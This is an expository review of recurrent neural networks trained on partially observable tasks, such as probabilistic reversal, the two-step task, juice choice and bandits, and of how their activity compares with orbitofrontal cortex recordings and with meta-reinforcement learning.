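# Recurrent networks trained on partially observable tasks as models of the orbitofrontal cortex

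## What are hidden task states, and why compare a trained network with the orbitofrontal cortex?

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eye sockets. It is active when people and other animals make decisions about rewards, and damage to it impairs some kinds of learning but not others. Neuroscientists have disagreed about its function since the nineteenth century. One influential proposal is that OFC activity tracks which situation an animal is in, especially when the animal cannot identify the situation from what it can see, hear or smell.

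A hidden task state is a fact about a task that determines rewards or events but that the animal cannot observe directly. For example, food may have moved from under the left cup to under the right one, though the cups look the same as before. *Cocaine disrupts hidden states in the brain* (Le and Keiflin, 2026) explains that one cue can predict different outcomes in different contexts, so the brain has to infer the context. A recurrent neural network, whose activity feeds back into itself and so carries information through time, faces the same problem when researchers train it on such a task. Researchers can then compare its activity with recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). To interpret any resemblance, we need to know what a system must compute to track hidden task states and why researchers think the OFC might do this.

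### The proposal that the OFC represents the task state

The oldest evidence comes from brain damage. Animals without an OFC still learn which option is rewarded, but they are slower to change their choice when the rewards are swapped. Earlier researchers attributed this to a failure to suppress the old response. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space*, Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues (2014) proposed instead that the OFC represents the animal's current position in a map of the task.

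Such a map consists of states and the transitions between them. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* gives the example of a pedestrian at a kerb, for whom "wait" leads back to the kerb, while "go" leads to the far pavement with probability 0.6 and to hospital with probability 0.4. Wilson and colleagues proposed that the OFC is needed to separate states that look alike but differ in what follows, for instance by drawing on memory of the last trial. They did not claim that only the OFC represents states, since sensory areas can represent any state that a visible stimulus marks. On their account, an animal without an OFC should still learn, but about a poorer set of states.

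Their simulation of a 1969 experiment by Butter makes this concrete. Monkeys pushed aside a plaque on the left or the right to get food. Only one side paid, and the sides swapped each time a monkey reached 90% correct. Monkeys with OFC lesions learned the first side normally and then made more errors on the reversals. Wilson and colleagues gave the intact and the lesioned model the same learning rule:

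Q(a, s) ← Q(a, s) + α [r − Q(a, s)]

Q(a, s) is the learned value of action a in state s, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, set to 0.03. The intact and lesioned models differed only in their states. The intact model had two, "food on the right" and "food on the left", and distinguished them using a memory of its last choice and the outcome. Once it had learned the action values for both states, a reversal required no new learning, because the model switched to the other state, whose values were still stored. The lesioned model had a single state, so after each reversal it had to overwrite the values learned in the previous block.

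Slow unlearning cannot explain the results on delayed alternation, where food always lies on the side opposite the monkey's last choice. With five seconds between trials, intact monkeys reached about 90% correct, while monkeys with OFC lesions were still at chance after 2,000 trials. But when Miller and Orbach removed the delay in 1972, lesioned monkeys could learn to alternate. Evidently they could still learn the value of alternating, as long as they did not have to remember their last choice to know the current state of the task.

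Recordings also support this view. In one pair of rat experiments that Wilson and colleagues review, about 77% of OFC neurons distinguished between odours when an odour's identity predicted reward. When reward depended on whether the odour matched the previous one, only 15% did so, and 63% encoded the match. *Lateral orbitofrontal cortex anticipates choices and integrates prior with current information* (Nogueira, Abolafia and colleagues, 2017) reports similar selectivity in a task where rats judged the interval between two tones and met the same interval again after every error. It was therefore useful to remember the last choice together with its outcome. OFC neurons encoded that combination before the next tones began, and few encoded information from two or more trials back. A state code is a pattern of activity that distinguishes one task state from another in this way.

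None of these recordings shows that behaviour depends on the code. Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* by silencing the OFC. Mice poked their noses into one of two ports for water. Only one port was active at a time, it gave water on only some pokes, and any poke could switch the active port without a cue. Since an inactive port never gives water, one reward proves that the current port is active, and further rewards add no information. A mouse that infers the hidden task state should therefore tolerate as many failures after one reward as after ten. A mouse that adds up rewards, a strategy the experimenters call stimulus-bound, should tolerate more failures after more rewards. Eighteen mice began with the stimulus-bound pattern and shifted to the inference pattern over 12 days of training. Silencing the OFC in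 six trained mice brought back the stimulus-bound pattern, with each earlier reward raising the number of failures they tolerated by about 0.36. Silencing the nearby anterior cingulate cortex made mice stay longer overall but left the inference intact.

That is good evidence that the OFC matters for inference, but it doesn't show which step failed. Vertechi and colleagues allow that the region might hold the state code, access or update it, or compute the probability of each state from a code held elsewhere. Caution is also needed because the rat OFC differs greatly in cell structure from the monkey OFC, and its medial and lateral parts probably do different jobs. Some researchers also still defend the older view that the OFC encodes economic value. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* attributes the effects of silencing rat OFC to the loss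 of a value signal. Still, the view that reversal learning is inference has spread well beyond its first proponents. A macaque study, *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, presents it as the more recent account of why reversals are hard.

### Value, prediction errors and beliefs

The formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards. The value of a state is the reward expected from now on, with later rewards usually counted for less:

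V(s_t) = E[r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent does not know the true values and has to improve its estimates from experience. It can do so with the reward prediction error, which is the reward obtained plus the new (discounted) value estimate, minus the value estimated before:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A positive error means things went better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate for the state it has just left. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes how midbrain dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like δ. This similarity is the basis of a well-established theory of dopamine, although several later findings have complicated it.

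Because the prediction error depends on which states the learner distinguishes, Wilson and colleagues could test their proposal against the value account. They returned to an experiment in which rats chose between two wells whose delays and amounts of juice changed from block to block. In intact rats, dopamine neurons fired strongly to unexpected rewards early in a block and less strongly later. If the OFC supplied the values themselves, rewards should stay unexpected without it, and firing should stay strong throughout the block. In rats with OFC lesions, however, firing declined in most kinds of block, except the one in which the wells swapped their short and long delays. A learner that cannot tell the wells apart would not detect this swap, because half of the rewards come early both before and after it. The lesioned model also wrongly predicted no decline in one other block, and Wilson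 and colleagues could correct this only by accounting for extra drops of juice that the experimenters had sometimes given to flagging rats.

All of this presupposes that the agent has some way of knowing its state. In a partially observable task it does not: the current observation fails to reveal everything needed to predict rewards and choose well. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot in an office building. If it reacts only to what its sensors report now, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. It needs memory, and the question is what to remember. Their answer is the belief state, the probability of each hidden task state given everything observed and done so far. After an action a and a new observation o, the agent updates its old belief b to a new belief b′:

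b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right uses the old belief to calculate the probability of s′ before the new observation is taken into account. In this sum, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ after the action. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of the new observation if s′ is the true state, so states that make the observation likely get more weight. The sign ∝ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1.

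Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the belief state is a sufficient summary of the past, so an agent that has it gains nothing from also keeping a record of what happened. Knowing only the most probable state would not be enough. A robot may do best to stop and look for a landmark if it is 51% sure which corridor it is in, but it should drive on if it is 99% sure, even though the most probable corridor is the same in both cases.

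### A reversal task worked through

Probabilistic reversal is the simplest task in which hidden task states matter. There are two options, A and B. The good option gives a reward with probability 0.8, and the other gives one with probability 0.2. After each trial, the options swap roles with probability 0.05, and no signal marks the swap. The hidden task state is which option is currently good.

An agent begins with a belief of 0.50 that A is good. It chooses A and gets a reward. A good A would have paid with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so the belief becomes

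(0.8 × 0.50) / (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 0.80

The options may now have swapped. A is good on the next trial if it was good and stayed so, or was bad and changed: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. The agent chooses A again and this time gets nothing. A good A fails with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.8, which gives

(0.2 × 0.77) / (0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.23) = 0.456

Allowing for another possible swap brings this to 0.46. The probability that A pays next is then 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.48, against 0.52 for B, and the agent should try B. (The general equation puts the change of state before the observation and the example puts it after. The two operations simply alternate, so the order affects only the point at which one reads off the belief.)

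The agent now prefers B, although it has never chosen it. Its estimate for B fell to 0.34 after the reward on A and rose again after the failure, because both options depend on the same hidden fact. The simple learning rule given earlier, with a single state, would have left B at 0.50 throughout. Each reward in an unbroken run on A also raises the belief by less than the one before, to 0.77, 0.89, 0.92 and then 0.93. The belief can never pass 0.95, because a swap is always possible.

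The prediction errors also differ. On the second trial, the belief-based agent expects a reward from A with probability 0.66, so the missing reward produces an error of −0.66. A one-state learner with α = 0.03 would have raised its estimate for A only from 0.50 to 0.515, so its error would be −0.515. Such differences let experimenters look for signs of beliefs in dopamine recordings.

### Why a recurrent network is a candidate

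The belief update uses only the previous belief and the latest observation. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, write it as b_t = f(b_{t−1}, o_t) and point out that a recurrent network has the same form:

z_t = f(z_{t−1}, o_t)

Here z_t is the network's activity at time t, meaning the values of all its units. Machine-learning papers call this the network's "hidden state", which is easy to confuse with the hidden states of the task. In the reversal task, the input o_t must include the network's last choice as well as the reward, because a failure on A and a failure on B support opposite conclusions.

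The two equations differ in where f comes from. For the belief update, f is Bayes' rule, and the modeler has to supply the task's probabilities (0.8, 0.2 and 0.05). In the network, f depends on connection weights that start out random. Training adjusts them until the network predicts reward well or earns a lot of it, without specifying that hidden task states exist. Hennig and colleagues see several advantages in this as an account of animals. Like the network, an animal does not start with the task's probabilities. A full belief state also grows with the number of states in the environment and includes states that don't affect reward, whereas a network of fixed size can leave those out.

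The shared form shows that a recurrent network could carry beliefs, but not that a trained one will. The running average that Vertechi and colleagues use to model a stimulus-bound mouse has the same form, since it computes a new number from the old number and the latest outcome. Training might produce that average, Bayes' rule, or some shortcut that earns nearly as much reward. The researcher chooses the task, the architecture and the training signal but does not specify the state code, so it is informative to test whether the code that appears resembles the one in the OFC. The comparison can also extend to learning itself, as in meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), where slow changes of weights produce a network that learns quickly through its activity alone.

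### Reading a state out of activity

A network of fifty units produces fifty unlabeled numbers at every time step. To find out whether they contain a belief, researchers fit a decoder, a simple function that estimates a chosen variable from recorded or simulated activity. Hennig and colleagues use a linear decoder: they look for the matrix W that, multiplied by the network's activity z_t, comes as close as possible to the true belief b_t over many time steps. They then test the same W on sessions not used for fitting, because a decoder with enough free weights could otherwise appear to succeed by fitting noise.

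The method also works on brain data with little change. In *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016) scanned people during a decision task with 16 states. Participants had to remember parts of each state because the screen did not show them. Pattern classifiers, which are decoders for categories, could identify these unobservable states from OFC activity.

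Decoding a belief from activity means little unless the decoder is simple. A sufficiently flexible decoder could compute the belief from any activity that preserved the last few choices and rewards, so it would succeed on a network that had not inferred the belief. Even a linear decoder shows only that the information is available, and the network or brain area may not use it. Decoding is therefore one of several measures of similarity.

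### The two-step task

Besides reversal, much of this research relies on the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. Each trial began with a choice between two options, here called left and right, which led to one of two second-step states, X or Y. On 70% of trials, a common transition took the participant from left to X or from right to Y. On the rest, a rare transition led to the other state. The participant then made another choice, which could win money. The probabilities of winning drifted slowly over the session.

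Model-free and model-based learning favor different choices after a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose a participant chooses left, unexpectedly lands in Y, and wins. A model-free agent stores how much reward has followed each action, but not why, so it will choose left again. A model-based agent knows the transitions, so it should switch to right, which is more likely to lead to Y. If left had instead led to X, as it usually does, and the participant had won there, both strategies would favor choosing left again.

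Daw and colleagues tested 17 people over 201 trials each and found both patterns at once. In the model that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

Later work often uses the simpler version of the task that Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) analysed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. Common transitions occur on 80% of trials, there is no second choice, and one second-step state is rewarded with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, until the two reverse. These changes make model-based planning worthwhile. In simulations of the original task, the best model-based agent was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the best model-free agent on 55.8%. In the simpler version, the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%.

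But the simpler version is also a reversal task. Its hidden task state is which second-step state is currently more likely to give a reward, and an agent can infer this as in the example with A and B. If the agent starts from even odds, a reward in Y raises its belief that Y is the good state to 0.80. Ignoring the small chance of a reversal, choosing right then leads to reward with probability 0.61 and choosing left with probability 0.39, so the agent should switch, as the planner does. Akam and colleagues showed that an agent can produce this pattern without planning, by tracking the hidden task state and following a fixed rule learned from reward (if Y is good, choose right). When an animal or a network switches after a rare, rewarded transition, we therefore cannot tell from its choices alone whether it planned or inferred the hidden task state.

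## Which orbitofrontal findings did the first network models reproduce?

Wilson and colleagues specified the two states of their reversal model by hand. An animal has to find such states for itself, and they did not explain how a circuit of neurons could do this. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) showed in *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition during reinforcement learning* that it may take little learning. They used a reservoir network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and never change. Training adjusts only the weights leading out of it. A large random network responds to each combination of inputs with a different pattern of activity, so it distinguishes many possible task states before training and only has to learn which choice to make for each pattern.

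### A random network that learns to reverse

The reservoir has 500 units, and each connects to any other with probability 0.1. Three input units encode whether the network chose A, whether it chose B, and whether it got a reward on the last trial. Each input unit connects to about a fifth of the reservoir. The inputs last half a second, and the next choice depends on the activity of two output units 200 milliseconds after the inputs end. Output unit k adds up the firing rates y_i of the reservoir units, each multiplied by a weight w_ik, and the network is more likely to choose the option whose output unit has the larger sum.

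Once the choice has paid or failed to pay, the output weights change:

Δw_ik = η (r − E[r]) (y_i − y_th) z_k

The first bracket is the prediction error, the reward r minus the expected reward E[r], which the model sets equal to its probability of choosing the option it chose. The second bracket is the activity of the reservoir unit, measured from a threshold of 0.2, and z_k is the activity of the output unit, which is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the other. The learning rate η is 0.001. A larger reward than expected therefore strengthens the connections from active reservoir units to the chosen output, and a smaller one weakens them. After each update, the model rescales the weights to keep them from growing without limit. The rule uses only the activity at the two ends of a connection and one error signal shared by all connections, so a brain could plausibly use something like it.

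In the reversal task, one option was always rewarded and the other never was, and the two swapped every 100 trials. Zhang and colleagues counted the errors the network made before it got 24 of 30 consecutive trials right. The count fell as the network went through more reversals, as it does in intact animals. When they modeled an OFC lesion by removing the reward input, the improvement disappeared, although the learning rule and learning rate were the same. When they stopped all training after the fiftieth reversal, the intact network still adapted to each new swap within a few trials. By then it could reverse without changing its weights, like Wilson and colleagues' intact model.

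### Why some units keep what they learn

Some reservoir units responded to the choice, some to the reward, and others to a particular combination of the two. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the whole population with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. Three directions accounted for 92.0% of the variance and separated four states: A rewarded, A unrewarded, B rewarded and B unrewarded.

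Suppose a unit responds only to "A rewarded", with a firing rate of 0.7 (an invented figure). While A is good, the network tends to choose A again after a reward. If it does so with probability 0.6 and is rewarded, the unit's weight onto output A grows by 0.001 × (1 − 0.6) × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.0002. Then the options swap. The next choice of A goes unrewarded, and the weight shrinks by 0.001 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0003. This happens only once, because the state "A rewarded" does not occur again until the options swap back. Until then, the unit is nearly silent and its weight hardly changes. When A becomes good again, learning resumes roughly where it stopped.

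If a unit responds to every choice of A, rewarded or not, its weight onto output A increases while A is good and decreases with each unrewarded choice of A in the next block. In the simulations, the weights of such units fluctuated around their starting values, while those of the combination units moved further apart over many reversals.

The combination units are also necessary for choosing correctly. A good player of this game chooses A after "A rewarded" and "B unrewarded", and B after "A unrewarded" and "B rewarded". If the reservoir had only separate units for choice and for reward, the output's preference for A would be the sum of a contribution from the choice and a contribution from the reward. The preferences in the first two states would then add up to the same total as those in the other two, because each total would include each of the four contributions (A, B, reward, no reward)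 once. But the first total should be positive and the second negative, so no setting of the output weights can solve the task. A random nonlinear network provides the missing combinations without training. Nogueira and colleagues found the same kind of combination in rat OFC.

To check that the trained network relied on its "A rewarded" units, Zhang and colleagues silenced 50 of them at the moment of decision in blocks where A was good. The network then failed to reach the criterion in more than half of the blocks. Silencing 50 units selective for the choice of A impaired performance much less.

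Calling the loss of the reward input an OFC lesion is an interpretation, since all 500 units remain in place. Zhang and colleagues argue that the OFC and its neighbors receive both sensory and reward information, so a brain without them would have to learn without the combination. They also acknowledge that OFC lesions do not produce the classic reversal deficit when they spare the nerve fibers passing through or near the region. They reply that these fibers probably carry reward information from the midbrain, and that neighboring areas can take over if they still receive it. If they are right, the simulation shows what a circuit anywhere in the prefrontal cortex loses without reward input, and some of the older lesion results may not be due to damage to the OFC itself.

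### A memory of one trial

Zhang and colleagues next gave the reservoir the simpler two-step task, with the rewards reversing every 50 trials. Six inputs came on in sequence: the two first choices, the two second-step states, reward and no reward. With training, the network learned to repeat its choice after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, which is the pattern expected of a planner. A network without the reward input did not develop this pattern. Units that combined the second-step state with the outcome had the output weights that best separated the two choices, while units that combined the first choice with the outcome mattered less. Three principal components again explained most of the variance (83.97%), this time with eight states to distinguish.

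The network neither planned nor inferred the hidden task state in any full sense. Zhang and colleagues tested whether its choices depended on up to ten past trials and found that only the last one mattered. Akam and colleagues call this kind of learner a reward-as-cue agent, because it uses the latest second-step state and outcome as a cue and has learned which choice goes with each cue. The network could hardly do more, because the model resets the reservoir's activity at the start of every trial. The recurrent connections carry information between events within a trial, but only the last choice and outcome carry over to the next trial, because the modelers feed them back in as inputs.

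Remembering one trial is enough when one option is always rewarded and the other never is, because a single outcome then reveals the hidden task state, but it is not enough when rewards are probabilistic. In the worked example with A and B, a run of rewards on A raises the belief that A is good to 0.93. One failure lowers it only to about 0.74 by the next trial, so an agent with beliefs should stay with A. An agent that remembers only one trial has to treat this failure the same as one that follows a run of failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning rule fails to extract information that the reservoir would have to hold across trials. The model therefore has a state code for recent events, which its output weights turn into good choices, but it has no belief state.

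The fixed connections raise another difficulty, because many OFC neurons change what they respond to when rewards reverse, and a reservoir unit cannot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such neurons may have encoded a combination of stimulus and reward all along, and would only appear to change if the experimenter sorted their responses by stimulus. This explains that finding well, but they also predict that the OFC should represent different stimuli about equally strongly, even if their relevance to the task differs greatly. The odor experiments that Wilson and colleagues reviewed fit this prediction poorly, because far fewer rat OFC neurons distinguished between the odors when an odor's identity did not predict reward. Something in the real circuit, or in its inputs, seems to adapt to the task.

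### Value units in a network that knows no values

Much of the case for the rival view, that the OFC encodes economic value, comes from a 2006 study by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad. Monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. Some OFC neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer (offer value), others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose (chosen value), and others tracked which juice it chose. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory proposes that these cells are the building blocks of a decision circuit, because together they represent the decision's inputs and outputs.

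Zhang and colleagues gave their reservoir the same task, with one input for the amount of each juice. They sorted its units using the ten categories from the monkey study and found units in nine of them. The missing category, for the ratio of the unchosen to the chosen value, was rare in the monkeys. The proportions of units in each category were similar but not identical to those in the recordings, and they stayed stable when the noise level or input strength changed.

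This is not clearly a success for the reservoir, because its units had no information about the relative value of the juices. In the simulation, juice A was worth twice as much as juice B, but that ratio affected only the training of the output weights. The choice also took place downstream of the reservoir. A "chosen value" unit in this network therefore cannot be responding to the preference that defines chosen value, only to some mixture of the two amounts. A unit that roughly adds the amounts will correlate with chosen value, since the chosen juice tends to be worth more when both offers are large, and a unit that responds to their difference will correlate with the choice. The analysis assigned units to variables by linear regression, which cannot distinguish such a correlation from a real computation of value. Real OFC neurons may do more than this, but finding the categories does not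 establish that they do.

### Training the whole network

Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained the internal connections as well. Their model consists of two recurrent networks. A decision network receives the task's inputs and selects actions. A value network receives the decision network's activity and the selected actions, and predicts how much reward is still to come in the trial. The weights θ of the decision network then move in the direction

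Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | u_1:t) × [R_t − v_t]

Here π_θ(a_t | u_1:t) is the probability that the network gives to action a_t after the inputs up to time t. The gradient ∇_θ is the change in the weights that would make this action more likely. The bracket is the reward R_t obtained from time t onwards minus the value network's prediction v_t. An action therefore becomes more likely if it leads to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. The value network learns to minimise the squared difference between R_t and v_t. To compute the gradient, the algorithm traces the effect of every weight back through all earlier time steps, which Song and colleagues concede is not biologically plausible.

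Song and colleagues trained recurrent networks on several tasks and compared most of them with recordings from areas other than the OFC, mainly the dorsolateral prefrontal and parietal cortex. For the OFC they used the juice task. The network could observe the type and amount of each juice but had to learn from reward what a juice was worth. When one unit of A was set to be worth 2.2 units of B, the trained network was indifferent between one unit of A and 2.0 units of B. When the ratio was set to 4.1, it was indifferent at 4.0. Among the active units of the value network, roughly 60% were selective for offer value, 20% for chosen value and 20% for the choice alone. The decision network also contained units with diverse tuning, so this variety was not unique to the value network, the part of the model that Song and colleagues compare with the OFC.

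The value network guides learning but does not select actions, so removing it from a trained model would not change the model's choices. Song and colleagues suggest that this could explain why OFC damage causes broad but subtle learning deficits. The design also agrees with the claim that value signals in rat OFC drive learning rather than choice. However, according to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers*, electrical stimulation experiments have causally linked the offer values encoded in the OFC to choices. Vertechi and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with this design, because silencing the OFC affected mice that had already learned the task. In Song and colleagues' model, the decision network would track the active port.

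### One circuit for five tasks

Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, wanted a model closer to a real circuit. Song and colleagues' units had gates, which adjust how fast a unit changes and how much input it takes from the others but have no clear biological counterpart. Battista and colleagues used a single recurrent network without gates and with two outputs, one for actions and one for expected reward. Each unit either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to, as most neurons do, and 80% of the units are excitatory. The researchers trained 20 such networks by reward on five tasks: the standard juice choice, a version with uncertain rewards, choices between bundles of two goods, choices among three goods, and a sequential version in which the first offer disappears before the second arrives.

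All 20 networks developed units selective for offer value, chosen value and choice. At the peak, about 40% to 50% of units were selective for the main variables, a share that Battista and colleagues describe as consistent with recordings. Selectivity for offer value appeared first in each trial, followed by chosen value and then choice. Battista and colleagues also point out that, in this task, chosen value correlates strongly with the sum of the offers, and choice with their difference. These correlations also make the reservoir's units hard to interpret.

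Because the model can be fully inspected, Battista and colleagues could study how it makes choices as well as classify its units. When they deleted all recurrent connections, the networks could no longer choose, but their activity still encoded the values of the offers. The input weights alone computed these values by approximating the product of amount and probability. In another 50 networks, they varied the worth of one good, and the average input weight for that good's quantity tracked the preference shown by the network's choices (R² = 0.84). The recurrent connections compared the values. Excitatory units for one option drove inhibitory units that suppressed the excitatory units for the other, until one option won.

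Of the five tasks, only the sequential task requires a network to remember an offer it can no longer observe, and it recruited its own group of units. When Battista and colleagues silenced this group, performance on the sequential task fell while the other tasks remained largely intact. Networks trained only on the standard task failed badly on the sequential one. Training on visible offers evidently produces value units but not the memory that a partially observable task requires.

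### Comparing ten designs with the same neurons

If many different networks contain the familiar cell types, a more demanding comparison is needed. In *Irrational decisions reflect robustness constraints on value computations implemented by orbitofrontal circuits*, Bénon, Pessiglione and colleagues (2026) used recordings that Hunt and colleagues published in 2018, including recordings of 189 OFC neurons from two macaques. The monkeys chose between two options, each with a probability and an amount of juice. Cues for these appeared one at a time and then vanished, and a monkey could decide at any point after the second.

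Bénon and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each of ten designs. Half of the designs computed the value of both options, and the other half computed only the difference. The designs also varied in whether they labeled the options as left and right, first and second, or attended and unattended. The first version of the study, Bénon and Daunizeau's *Biological profits of irrational computations in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2025), describes small networks in which nine units that encode the current cue feed ten recurrent units that combine it with earlier cues. It also explains that training gave the networks the correct expected values as targets, with an average standing in for any cue not yet shown, so they did not learn value from reward.

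All ten designs made the same choices, so behavior could not distinguish them. Bénon and colleagues used two measures to compare the networks with the OFC. The first calculates how similar the activity patterns are for every pair of the 20 possible first cues, then tests whether pairs that are similar in the network are also similar in the brain. The second compares how sensitivity to current and earlier cues persists over a trial. Untrained networks already resembled the OFC to some extent because they responded to the same cues, so Bénon and colleagues tested whether training increased the resemblance.

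Training made the networks more similar to the OFC on both measures in only two of the ten designs. Both designs received each cue labeled as belonging to the first or second option. One computed the values of the attended and unattended options, the other computed the difference between them, and the data could not distinguish the two designs. Designs that received left and right labels tended to become less similar to the OFC as they learned. In the two successful designs, the improvement was large on the measure based on cue similarity, at 1.39 and 1.52 standard deviations. It was small on the measure of memory across the trial, at 0.30 and 0.14, although changes of this size easily reach statistical significance with 1,000 networks.

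The monkeys chose the option with the lower expected value about 20% of the time. When Bénon and colleagues retrained the recurrent connections of the two selected designs to predict the monkeys' actual choices, accuracy rose from 79% to 83%, and the networks became more similar to the OFC on the memory measure. This held even for the monkey whose choices they had not used. The retrained networks resembled the OFC more than the dorsolateral prefrontal or anterior cingulate cortex, by at least 0.65 standard deviations. They also tolerated damage better than the networks that chose rationally, and Bénon and colleagues speculate that evolution favored a more robust circuit even though it made some bad choices. The closer resemblance to the OFC than to its neighbors is the more useful result here, because the original networks already contained all three types of value units, so counting those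 units could not have shown it.

### When nothing is hidden

Value units appear in a random network that has no access to values, in a critic that makes no choices, in a single circuit that both evaluates and chooses, and in small networks that learn values from given targets. Finding them in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model works like the OFC. Value cells in the OFC are also weak evidence against the state account, because the value and state accounts predict many of the same cells. In the juice task, for example, the offers on the screen are the task state, so a neuron that follows the amount of one juice also distinguishes between states.

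A reversal task can distinguish a value code from a state code. Suppose an animal is 80% sure that A is good, and at another time 80% sure that B is good. With the probabilities from the earlier example, its better option is rewarded with probability 0.68 in both cases. A neuron that encodes only the value of the best option should respond identically, whereas a state code has to differ, even though the display is the same. No version of the juice task allows this comparison, because a different state there always means a different offer.

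The tasks also differ in where a network can store the information it needs. A juice's value is not visible, but it stays fixed throughout training, so slow weight changes can store it, as they did in the input weights of Battista and colleagues' networks. When a hidden task state changes every few trials, the network has to carry the current state in its activity from one trial to the next, unless its weights change very fast. None of these models had to learn to carry a state in this way.

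## How can training on reward build a second learning process inside a network?

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains a network on a long series of related problems, each with a different answer. An ordinary reward-driven algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over thousands of these problems. Because the answer keeps changing, the network has to hold what it learns about each problem in its activity. If the training succeeds, the network can work out the answer to a new problem within a few trials, with no further change to its weights.

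Two groups described the method in November 2016. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) adapted a 2001 technique in which recurrent networks learned from correct answers, replacing the correct answers with rewards. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) presented nearly the same design. It describes a "slow" algorithm that has to find a "fast" learning algorithm, which is encoded in the network's weights. The network's activity stores what the fast algorithm has learned about the current problem.

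### The slow algorithm

At every time step, the network receives the current observation, its last action and the last reward. In most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the recurrent layer consists of 48 long short-term memory (LSTM) units. Each unit copies its contents from one step to the next by default, and learned gates control what the unit adds, discards and outputs, so the layer can retain information for many trials. The network uses this layer's activity, z_t, to compute a probability for each action, π_θ(a | z_t), and an estimate of value, V_θ(z_t).

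The training algorithm, called advantage actor-critic, moves the weights θ in the direction

δ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | z_t) + β_v δ_t ∇_θ V_θ(z_t) + β_e ∇_θ H(π_θ)

δ_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V_θ(z_{t+k}) − V_θ(z_t)

When k is 1, δ_t is the reward prediction error defined earlier. With a larger k, the algorithm uses the actual rewards from several steps before relying on its value estimate. The first two terms train the choices and the value estimate much as in Song and colleagues' networks. H is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The third term therefore discourages the network from settling on one action too early. The constants β_v and β_e weight the second and third terms. Because the algorithm also traces gradients back through time, it can strengthen a connection that helped store an outcome many trials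 before that outcome became useful.

Wang and colleagues' simplest experiment is a two-armed bandit, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two options. Each option gives a reward with a probability that stays fixed within an episode of 100 trials. At the start of every episode, the experimenters reset the network's activity and draw both probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The weights therefore cannot store which option is better, as they could store the value of a juice. Always choosing the left option earns an average of 0.5 rewards per trial, while an agent that knew the better option in every episode would average two thirds. To do better than 0.5, the network has to base its choices on what happened earlier in the same episode, and training favors weights that make it do so.

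### One episode with the weights frozen

After 20,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that an ideal learner in such an episode only has to remember the number of successes and failures for each option. If all reward probabilities are equally likely beforehand, its estimate of an option's reward probability is (successes + 1) / (choices + 2).

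Both estimates therefore begin at 0.50. The learner chooses left and gets a reward, which raises its estimate for left to 2/3. It chooses left again and gets no reward, so the estimate returns to 0.50. The two options now look equally good, but the learner has never tried right. It should choose right next, because it knows less about that option and can use what it learns in the remaining 98 trials.

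A network with frozen weights can do something similar only through its activity. Suppose that on trial 11 of two episodes, the network has just chosen left and received no reward. Left had been rewarded on eight of the previous ten trials in one episode and on two in the other. The weights and current inputs are the same in both episodes, so if the network tends to stay with left in the first and switch in the second, the difference must come from activity that has persisted since earlier trials. This memory distinguishes the network from Zhang and colleagues' reservoir, which could also reverse with frozen weights but retained information about only the last trial.

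Averaged over the best five of 100 training settings, the trained networks lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the optimal solution. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. Duan and colleagues tested larger problems. With five options and 100 trials, their network earned 78.7 rewards on average, against 78.3 for an approximation of the optimal method, but with 50 options and 500 trials, it earned 438.9 against 463.7. A network of the same design closed this gap when they trained it to imitate the approximation's choices. The network's activity could therefore support a better learning process than the one reward training had produced.

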